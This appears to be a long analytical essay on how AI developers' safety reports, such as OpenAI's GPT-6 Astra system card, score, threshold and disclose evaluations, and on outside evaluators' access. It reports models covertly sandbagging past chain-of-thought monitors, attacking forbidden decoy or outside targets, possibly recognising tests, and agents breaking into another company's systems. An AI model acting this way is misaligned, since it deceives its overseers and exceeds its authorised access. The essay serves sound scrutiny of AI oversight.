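The rule changes the outcome only on the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions. Judging by the percentages, Astra got 38 right and declined about 16. Dropping those 16 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. But if Astra had guessed at random among the four options on those questions, it would have got about 4 more right, for a total of 70%, which is below the threshold. The result therefore depends on how Astra is assumed to have done on the questions it declined. OpenAI treats Astra as High because three of the four tests are above their thresholds. With raw scores, only two would have been, but OpenAI would probably have made the same decision, since it calls the classification precautionary.

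SecureBio, whose results appear in the same card, excludes refusals when scoring, so its 57.8% on a virology test and OpenAI's 63.11% were calculated under different rules.

The rule also makes progress harder to judge. If a developer trains each new model to refuse more, the adjusted score goes up even when the model's ability stays the same. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to this effect, and *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a 2026 commentary on the web forum LessWrong, agrees. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explained that the company counted refusals as successes "internally". Its chart of the tacit knowledge test apparently showed unadjusted scores, though, since OpenAI cited refusals to explain a dip in one of them. For Astra, OpenAI published both adjusted and unadjusted scores, so readers can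 calculate the rule's effect.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as solving a task. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it once failed to exploit the flaw named in its instructions and got in through a different published flaw that it remembered. It still received full credit. On ExploitGym, another hacking test in the card, this would have counted as a failure because the model has to use the intended flaw. OpenAI warns that Astra's exposure to old flaws may have inflated its ExploitBench score.

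### Thirty clean trials

Even a score of zero leaves room for judgement, because what it rules out depends heavily on the number of trials. Suppose a model behaves well in all 30 trials of a test for some harmful act. If its true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of 30 clean trials is (1 − p)^30. When p is 9.5%, that chance is about 5%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, 30 clean trials therefore rule out only rates above roughly 9.5%. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 clean trials, because 0.95^59 is the first power of 0.95 to fall below 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate is 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

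In the version of the AI Security Institute's exercise that ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who did only 30 runs would have had about an 89% chance of seeing no attacks.

Low success rates also add up over repeated attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10). Evaluators can report the rate for a single attempt or for several. OpenAI scored GPT-5.3-Codex on one set of hacking challenges by whether any of 12 attempts succeeded, and on another by single attempts, because it wanted the second set to measure consistency. For Astra, it reported a test by the security company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down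 from 27.0% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, which would have sounded much safer. This conversion is rough because real attacks vary.

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. More trials do not help if the model can tell that it is in a test. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and left an easier, forbidden target within reach as a decoy. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI amended this part to stress that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The LessWrong commentary suggests that Astra may have recognised the trap, which would make the sudden drop to zero a bad sign, but the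 result alone can't show whether it did.

### Thresholds and the people who apply them

For three of the four High tests, OpenAI set the threshold at roughly the score of an expert who beats 80% of other experts. On the published protocols test, which 19 scientists also took, the threshold was 54%. The earlier GPT-5.3-Codex card gives the scientists' median score as 42%. Astra's raw score of 41.36% is just below that median and its adjusted score of 45.37% is just above it, so if OpenAI had used the median as the threshold, the result would have depended on how it treated refusals. Laboratory science can't settle whether people should start to worry when a model matches a typical scientist or only when it matches an unusually good one.

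OpenAI had no such scores to use for the Critical tests. It writes that setting a threshold for three of them "is difficult", and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It set the SHP2 threshold at 0.60, well above Astra's score of 0.40. OpenAI calls its approach preliminary and expects to revise it, but does not say how far the 14 experts disagreed. A reader would want to know if several of them had suggested 0.40. Anthropic has had similar trouble with thresholds that have no natural unit. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how it made its key autonomy threshold measurable and reports the results of an internal survey.

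At OpenAI, the company's leaders make the final decision after a Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, rather than by scores alone. For Astra's safeguards, they relied on an internal report with details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI explained that passing all three of its hacking tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High classification, and that the same people had considered earlier models' scores "alongside other relevant evidence". There are good reasons to use judgement, because the tests are imperfect and a rigid formula would have all their faults. But an outsider who recalculated every score correctly could still get the decision wrong. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's marginal threshold decisions as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

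### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Astra writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and automated monitors check this reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI found that such monitoring had become less reliable. In one experiment, its researchers told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught Astra less than 11% of the time and Sol nearly always. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

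OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It adds that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors. Monitors also did much better when they had access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and in one sabotage test they missed almost nothing. OpenAI extended this fuller monitoring to most outside use of Astra with tools.

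These are substantial points in favour of release. However, no measurement can show how much behaviour must improve to make up for a given loss of oversight, and OpenAI does not explain how it weighed the two. It promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It does not state the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a future model had crossed it.

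The argument is also partly circular. One of the main pieces of evidence for Astra's better behaviour is a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which it received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. OpenAI identified misconduct in the simulation by judging the chain of thought, which had become less informative, so some of the fall in flags could come from Astra revealing less. The decoy test doesn't have this problem, because attacking a target leaves traces whatever the model writes, so some evidence for release remains. Whether that evidence was strong enough is a question about acceptable risk, but OpenAI's answer appears among pages of technical results and is easy to mistake for a technical finding.

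### What the stock phrases leave out

The phrase "does not meet the threshold" leaves out how far below the threshold the result was and how confident the evaluators were in that finding. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 78.05% of a set of research debugging problems and was still below the "indicative threshold" for High capability in AI self-improvement, but that passage does not give the threshold. The LessWrong commentary criticizes the section for not making clear what result would have called for a reaction.

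Technical documents can also use the same words for clear cases and close ones. Anthropic called its decision that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for novel biological weapons "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reaches the same conclusion, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, but the biology paragraph in its summary includes no such qualification. Latour's account of how findings lose their caveats would predict this, although three summaries are a small sample and Opus 5.5 may have been an easier case.

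The value of the phrase "no evidence of" depends on how hard someone looked and whether the search could have succeeded. In the summary of the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it has "not seen evidence" that the model can hide reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Further on, it writes that results suggest Astra "does not have the ability". The second statement is based on an experiment in which OpenAI asked Astra to solve difficult mathematics secretly while doing a programming job, and a monitor looking for stray mathematics caught it every time. This is decent evidence about hiding mathematics from that monitor but weaker evidence about what Astra cannot do in general, and the LessWrong commentary rejects the general claim as unjustified.

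A related phrase limits the finding to results that met certain criteria. OpenAI reports that four outside companies found no jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) "that met these criteria". To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies block, and OpenAI also considered how much the jailbreak weakened the model's abilities. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it then took steps to fix them. Both statements can be true, but a reader who forgets the criteria will wrongly believe that no jailbreaks were found.

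*Expert judgement.* A reader needs to know who the experts were, what question they answered, who paid them and whether they agreed. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI credits "our in-house cybersecurity expert", apparently one person, with grading the difficulty of its hacking challenges. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that 12 gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only 3 described their background, such as their record of similar work.

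In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in its models is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two of which rate the danger "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but to much less if they share a weakness, for instance if a deceptive model could undermine more than one of them. How independent they are is also a judgement, and it affects the conclusion more than the choice between "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

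### Whether outsiders can contest a choice they can't recognise

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that people can contest a choice only if they can see it and recognise that it is not a technical one. Otherwise they also have no basis for holding anyone responsible if things go wrong. The paper's examples include both Astra decisions, on refusals and on monitoring. On this view, extra evaluators would not solve the problem, because they would still grade models against the developer's standards, and better science cannot settle what "harmful" means. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points at which such choices arise.

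The 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined offer some evidence that judgement calls go unstated. Only 12 of the reports stated any assumptions, although 23 of the 25 papers on evaluation reporting that the team also reviewed made stating them a central recommendation. By contrast, 18 of the reports acknowledged limitations. It is easier to admit in general terms that a test is imperfect than to write down the assumptions used to interpret it.

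The argument seems right about the monitoring decision, where the technical setting makes a decision about acceptable risk look like a finding. It is too strong about refusals. The LessWrong commentary identified the refusal rule's effect because OpenAI had described the rule, even though no label marked the rule as a value judgement. The rule is also partly technical, since it fills in missing data, and testing a helpful-only model could replace some of the guesswork. A reader who saw the rule purely as a value judgement might argue about caution when she should be asking for another experiment. Printing both scores probably helped critics more than a label would have. Still, the commentary came from someone who reads system cards closely, and a legislator who saw "90%" would most likely take it for a measurement.

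Developers can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they disclose many of these choices, that the choices are often reasonable, and that several err on the side of caution. Martino Lena accepts that the decisions in question may all be defensible and that OpenAI had disclosed the refusal rule to some extent. Counting refusals as successes makes a model look more dangerous, which tends to lead to stronger safeguards. When the ordinary and helpful-only versions of Astra got different scores on SHP2, OpenAI reported the higher one. It also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule the capability out. A dispute followed over whether the safeguards matched that classification. Mowshowitz, who is often scathing about system cards, tentatively accepted Anthropic's view that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 was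 low.

However, caution at one step does not make the whole chain cautious. A generous score is still poor evidence if the task poorly represents the real threat, and a high threshold can cancel out the generosity. Caution also creates problems for people other than the developer. Security teams sometimes need to build a sample attack to find out whether a flaw in their own systems is serious. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks in OpenAI's tests, compared with 92% under the company's programme for vetted defenders. A security team outside that programme might reasonably dispute how cautious OpenAI should be, but only if it recognised that OpenAI had made a choice.

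## What published safety reports leave out, and who can follow what they contain

Critics could see how much OpenAI's refusal rule mattered because OpenAI published the rule and both sets of scores. Published reports often lack that kind of detail. Several research teams have counted what developers disclose, and they broadly agree that companies tend to say which tests they ran and how the model scored, but seldom give enough information for anyone else to repeat the tests.

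### Counting what developers publish

In the largest count of settings missing from test reports, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They checked whether each record included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For an ordinary benchmark, these were only the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the maximum length of its answers. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside groups supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

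For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5% limit in 94 of 181 cases. Chance could explain some of these differences, because the limit does not account for sampling variation. The collection also includes many tests unrelated to catastrophe, such as school mathematics, so it is better evidence about general reporting habits than about safety reports.

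The best-known index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is broader in a different way, because it covers topics from training data to customer policies. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. IBM finished with 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Most companies published the results of risk tests, but often without the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a model's high test score comes from memorization.

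The average score fell from 58 to about 41 in a year, but the team had also made the test harder. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution about the comparison. Companies also cooperated less, and only 7 prepared their own reports, compared with 14 in 2024. Some of the decline is real, though it is hard to say how much. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training.

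Even when developers disclose something, readers may struggle to find it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model and 52 for information about evaluation. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

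The same team then used three language models to score the documentation of 50 models. Each language model searched the evidence on a topic and labelled the topic detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the team used the majority label. Tests for deceptive behaviour scored worst, losing 148 of a possible 200 points across the 50 models. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Majority voting can correct an occasional mistake by one of the three language models, but not a mistake that all three make.

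In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the risk management organisation SaferAI compared 12 safety frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the team expected low scores. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised considerably more by using commitments others had already made.

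The companies scored between 0% and 77% on the transparency of evaluation results, which covers what they promise to tell the public, governments and their own staff. Anthropic scored highest, OpenAI and Microsoft each got 64%, and Google DeepMind got 43%. All 12 companies scored zero on a related commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. That finding is out of date for at least Anthropic, because the study used its May 2025 policy and the current one allows an external reviewer to publish disagreements. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

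### What a high score leaves open

xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the Transparency Index and 16% in the SaferAI study. In the AI Transparency Atlas it reached about 80%, level with Microsoft and Anthropic at the top. All three results can be correct. A third of the Transparency Index concerns the resources that go into building a model, such as data, labour and electricity, and xAI disclosed almost none of that. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, and counted anything they could find in public. SaferAI looked only at the framework. A company can therefore choose the most flattering index and quote it truthfully.

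These studies are also limited because they count disclosures and commitments without judging their quality. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. In their scheme, a company earns credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It also earns credit for a promise it later breaks. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The studies can also underrate a company that takes more care than it documents.

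Suppose a developer tests for biological risk with a quiz of textbook questions. It publishes the questions, the code, the exact model version and the margin of error, then announces that the model is safe because it got only 60%. This report would score very well on an index that counts disclosures. It would still be poor evidence of safety, because failing a quiz does not show that a model can't help someone in a laboratory. In terms of the five conditions, a high score on the index is a sign of access and suggests that the claim may be testable, but not that it would pass the test.

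Counting disclosures is practical because two people can usually agree on whether a company has published its code, as the 89.4% agreement rate suggests. They may disagree about whether a test resembles a real attack, and an index based on such judgments would be harder to repeat each year and easier for a low-scoring company to dismiss.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, publishes an index that grades companies on their conduct as well as their documentation. In July 2026 no company scored above a C+, and the evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). But a grade for a whole company is little help to someone who wants to dispute a particular claim about a particular model.

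### Reviews that judge the evidence

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared each report's account of its chemical and biological tests with a checklist of what a specialist would need to know. All three reports failed the same seven criteria. For example, none gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

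Reed and colleagues also worked out how some omissions affected readers' conclusions. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six biological and chemical tests next to those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test. Even so, it would have given readers who thought Gemini's scores were mediocre a reason to reconsider.

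To evaluate o3, OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that nothing had changed. On a harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version probably no longer distinguished between strong models. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so nobody had concealed anything. But OpenAI's statement would have helped only readers who knew that a harder format existed and why it might matter.

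Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that the companies' results mostly did not justify their conclusions, usually because the companies did not explain how they got from one to the other. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and concluded that the model was close to its High threshold but still below it. OpenAI did not explain how the scores led to that conclusion, or what score would have changed it. However, Stein-Perlman thought Google's scores on hacking tests were low enough to suggest that its model was safe in that respect, although Google had not published a threshold.

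Stein-Perlman's examples of weak elicitation show how much a score can change when the model stays the same. In a test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind first gave its model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the success rate on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admits that he cherry-picked these cases because developers publish too little for a systematic comparison, so they don't show how common such errors are.

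Some of these complaints are out of date. OpenAI's report on Astra, published about 17 months after its o3 report, gives thresholds for its main biology tests, so critics can now argue about whether those thresholds are right.

However, a developer could answer every question on a reporting checklist and still be relying on weak tests. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the multiple-choice biology benchmarks that developers describe in public, so these tests provide little information about how dangerous a new model is. It also thought that many questions in one of them, WMDP, were more like a science quiz than real laboratory work. Google had used WMDP for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave, similarly argues that tests for misalignment are less reliable than developers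 suggest in their system cards and risk reports, since models can probably tell when they are being tested and might deliberately hide what they can do.

Reviews of this kind come closest to what a challenger needs, but they are scarce and depend on the judgement of a few people. Reed and colleagues reviewed only three reports, for practical reasons, and sometimes settled disagreements by majority vote. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words to justify their scores for 12 frameworks totalling just over 100 pages. Reports by outside evaluators are not necessarily easier to assess. Staufer and colleagues found that most of those they examined left out conflicts of interest and how much access the evaluators had to the model.

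### An experiment with a card and a report

All of these reviewers are specialists or committed amateurs. Other readers face further obstacles. For *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers about problems in AI evaluation reporting. They found that heavy technical vocabulary makes reports hard for non-experts to understand, and that the evidence is often spread over several documents in different formats. They also found that critics may not know where to send an objection or what will happen to it.

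Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested whether a shorter document helps. They recruited 65 AI developers, 65 people who work in legal compliance and 105 members of the American public, chosen to match the census by age, sex and race. The documents described two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. Each person received a full report on one system and, for the other, a card listing the benefits, risks, safeguards and data in short phrases and tables. After reading each document, participants wrote an email supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

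| Group | Email rating with report | Email rating with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance staff | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

Every group wrote better emails in less time with the card. Members of the public with the card got higher ratings than developers and compliance staff with the report, although the three groups had slightly different instructions. Participants' self-rated knowledge made no significant difference. For this task, the document's format seems to have mattered more than the reader's expertise.

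This result calls for caution, partly because the people who designed the card also rated the emails. To get top marks, an email had to give varied arguments about matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card has a section on each of these, so it may have worked partly as a template. The researchers also measured how well people used the information in front of them, not whether anyone noticed that a claim lacked support. One developer who used the card suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". A challenger needs that kind of suspicion, but it earned no credit in the experiment.

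A report about a supermarket checkout is also very different from a system card. People know what it is like to be filmed in a shop, but few have any experience of virology or of models that deceive their testers. Participants took less than ten minutes on average to read the full report and write their email, so the report must have been much shorter than the Astra system card. A longer and less familiar document would probably give non-specialists even more trouble, but that is a guess. A more relevant experiment would give people a real system card, or a shortened version, with a known weakness in its argument and count how many of them found it.

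### Why length cuts both ways

The o3 virology test shows how hard it is to write for everyone at once. The note about single-answer questions explained why two models of different ability had the same score. For a specialist, this was the most important detail on the page, but most other readers would have learned nothing from it. If OpenAI had cut such notes, ordinary readers would have found the report easier, but the specialist could no longer have caught the problem. A report that keeps every such detail for dozens of tests soon becomes too long for a legislator or a journalist.

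Astra's result on the tacit knowledge test has the same problem. Anyone can understand that the score was above the threshold, but they would need the raw score, the refusal rule and the question format to dispute it. A short summary can be impossible to contest even when the developer is not hiding anything.

Shorter documents may also be less convincing. Bogucka and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues, in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. That might be a reasonable reaction to a document that contains little evidence, but a developer could also take it as a reason to publish a long document that few people will read.

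An obvious compromise is to publish a plain summary alongside the full report. The supermarket card carried a code that linked to the full report. Reuel and colleagues built a website that shows the same record in two forms, a research view that lists each missing setting and a plain summary. Where a developer has not disclosed its prompts, the summary includes the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Someone with no technical training could ask a company or a minister about that. People interviewed during the site's development generally liked it, but the team had not yet systematically tested how well people could use it.

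Layered documentation helps only if the summary discloses the weak points of the detailed report, and someone has to choose what the summary includes. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 included none of the doubt that the company had expressed about a similar model, and it gave readers no reason to look further. Reuel and colleagues avoid some of this problem by using fixed rules to generate both layers from one record, so that gaps show up even when they are embarrassing. Such rules work for missing settings, but it is much harder to write one that detects a missing argument.

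### Whether AI can do the reading

Anyone can now give a system card to an AI model and ask for an explanation. A current model can define "sandbagging", find the paragraph about refusals in a long document and recalculate a score under a different rule. It can do this at any hour, for readers such as a parish councillor who would never get a meeting with a virologist. People often argue that these problems therefore no longer matter much, and there is a lot of truth in that.

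The Transparency Index contains one of the few direct comparisons of AI and human readers. For six companies that had not prepared their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched public documents by hand and also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, do the same search. For each company, the agent found information that the people had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found on 8. The human search had taken weeks. The agent did best with facts scattered over many web pages. It did worst on topics such as training data, which the team thought was because those topics required reading a few documents, such as model cards, in depth.

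A system card has to be read in depth, so the agent's weakness at this would have been serious in 2025. But Claude 4 is now several generations old, and today's models would very likely do much better. The team's other observation may hold for longer. The agent sometimes produced material that only looked relevant, and the researchers often needed deep knowledge of the subject to notice. A virologist can check an AI summary of a virology test, but the councillor, who needs the summary most, can't.

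She may also not know what to ask. If she asks a model whether Astra is dangerous, she will probably get a fair account of OpenAI's conclusions. She would learn more about the refusal rule by asking which of OpenAI's choices could have changed the result. That question works for almost any system card and requires no expertise, so a little advice about prompting could help a lot. Models might also be good at comparing documents. A model could point out that a doubt raised in one system card is missing from the next, which few people have the patience to check.

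Neither a person nor an AI model can recover information that a developer left out of a report. The Astra card doesn't show how far OpenAI's outside experts disagreed. The three reports that Reed and colleagues studied don't fully describe elicitation, so a model can't learn from them what the testers tried. A model can usefully identify the missing information, but it can also fill the gap with a plausible guess, which a hurried reader may mistake for a fact about the test.

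AI makes long reports much easier to handle for anyone with a capable model. The main drawback of publishing every elicitation setting and raw score was that it overwhelmed many readers, so developers now have less excuse for omitting these details on that ground. Secrecy and security remain separate reasons for withholding some of them. But companies can also use AI to write longer documents, so Wagner's worry about excess information may return on a larger scale, with both companies and their readers relying on AI to handle text that no person has read.

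A last difficulty is that readers may use a developer's own model to assess its reports. Wan and colleagues searched for information about Anthropic and other companies with an agent that ran on Anthropic's model. This caused no obvious trouble, because the researchers reviewed everything the agent found and also did their own searches. A legislator's office that asks Claude to assess a Claude system card, or ChatGPT to assess one from OpenAI, has no such check. These studies contain no evidence that models assess their own developers more favorably. But an office that wants to challenge a developer could sensibly put the same questions to a rival company's model and check the original document wherever the answers differ.

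## Who is able to check the claims, and how far they depend on developers

When a developer leaves something out of a safety report, outsiders need their own access to find it. Few people have it, and most of them got it from the developer. The table gives the typical position of each group that might check a safety evaluation, though arrangements vary widely within groups.

| Group | Access | Who pays | Who can stop publication |
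|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | Most internal material, including unreleased models | The developer | The developer |
| Third-party evaluators | From a few days with a model to months inside the company | Donors or the developer | Often the developer, at least for confidential details |
| Government institutes | Whatever developers agree to share | Taxpayers | The government, and the developer where it has agreed terms |
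| Regulators' technical staff | Confidential filings, and whatever the law lets them demand | Taxpayers | The regulator, which has to respect trade secrets |
| Academics | Released models and public documents | Universities and grants | Usually nobody |
| Journalists and commentators | The same, plus interviews and leaks | Readers and advertisers | Usually nobody outside the publication |

Developers' staff know the most, but speaking to outsiders can be risky for them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. All three had been closely involved in METR's review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Mowshowitz takes no position on whether the dismissals were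 justified, but thinks they may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do third-party evaluations, according to an estimate that NPR reported, and they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes contract language that bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Academics and commentators are freer to publish, mainly because developers have told them less. Journalists sometimes obtain more information, and Reuters was able to report the contract language because somebody showed it a contract.

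### What questions and answers can't settle

Most academics and commentators have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers. This is enough to disprove some claims. If a developer says its model will never explain how to make a certain poison, one conversation in which the model does so disproves the claim.

Black-box access is much less useful for disputing a low score. When a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. OpenAI could use a helpful-only version of Astra to separate some of these explanations, but an outsider has only the public version. She also can't retrain the model to test for hidden abilities. Even if she gets better performance from it, the developer can reply that she tested a different version or used different questions.

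Some safety claims cannot be checked from a model's answers alone. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not tried it during use inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Someone with black-box access could examine only the claim about tests, and only for released models. Checking the claim about training would require training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages. Checking the other two would require records of internal use and the models' full reasoning.

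Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators can attack a model more effectively if they can inspect and modify it, and know better where to look for problems if they can also see the code, data and internal test results.

But evaluators also need time to use the access they get. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the reviewers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The agents saved the reviewers time, but the reviewers then had to check the agents' work as well as OpenAI's.

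### Anthropic's terms for METR

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators would have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". But in the negotiations that followed, both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

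The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are more generous than that. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

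The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. It encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. In return, the team is bound by confidentiality agreements and does not share its work with other METR researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

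Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve what new evaluators publish while the two sides learn to work together. That may be sensible, but it means an evaluator has to earn the company's trust before it can publish freely.

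Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators as a way for the company to be publicly accountable without publishing everything relevant to safety. It compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but calls the comparison imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and has made no legal commitment to the public to keep it there. However, bank examiners normally report in confidence, so METR's readers should learn more than a bank's customers do.

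### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, the research nonprofit Transluce and the research company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four receive access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems. Each agreement has its own subject and limits.

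| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
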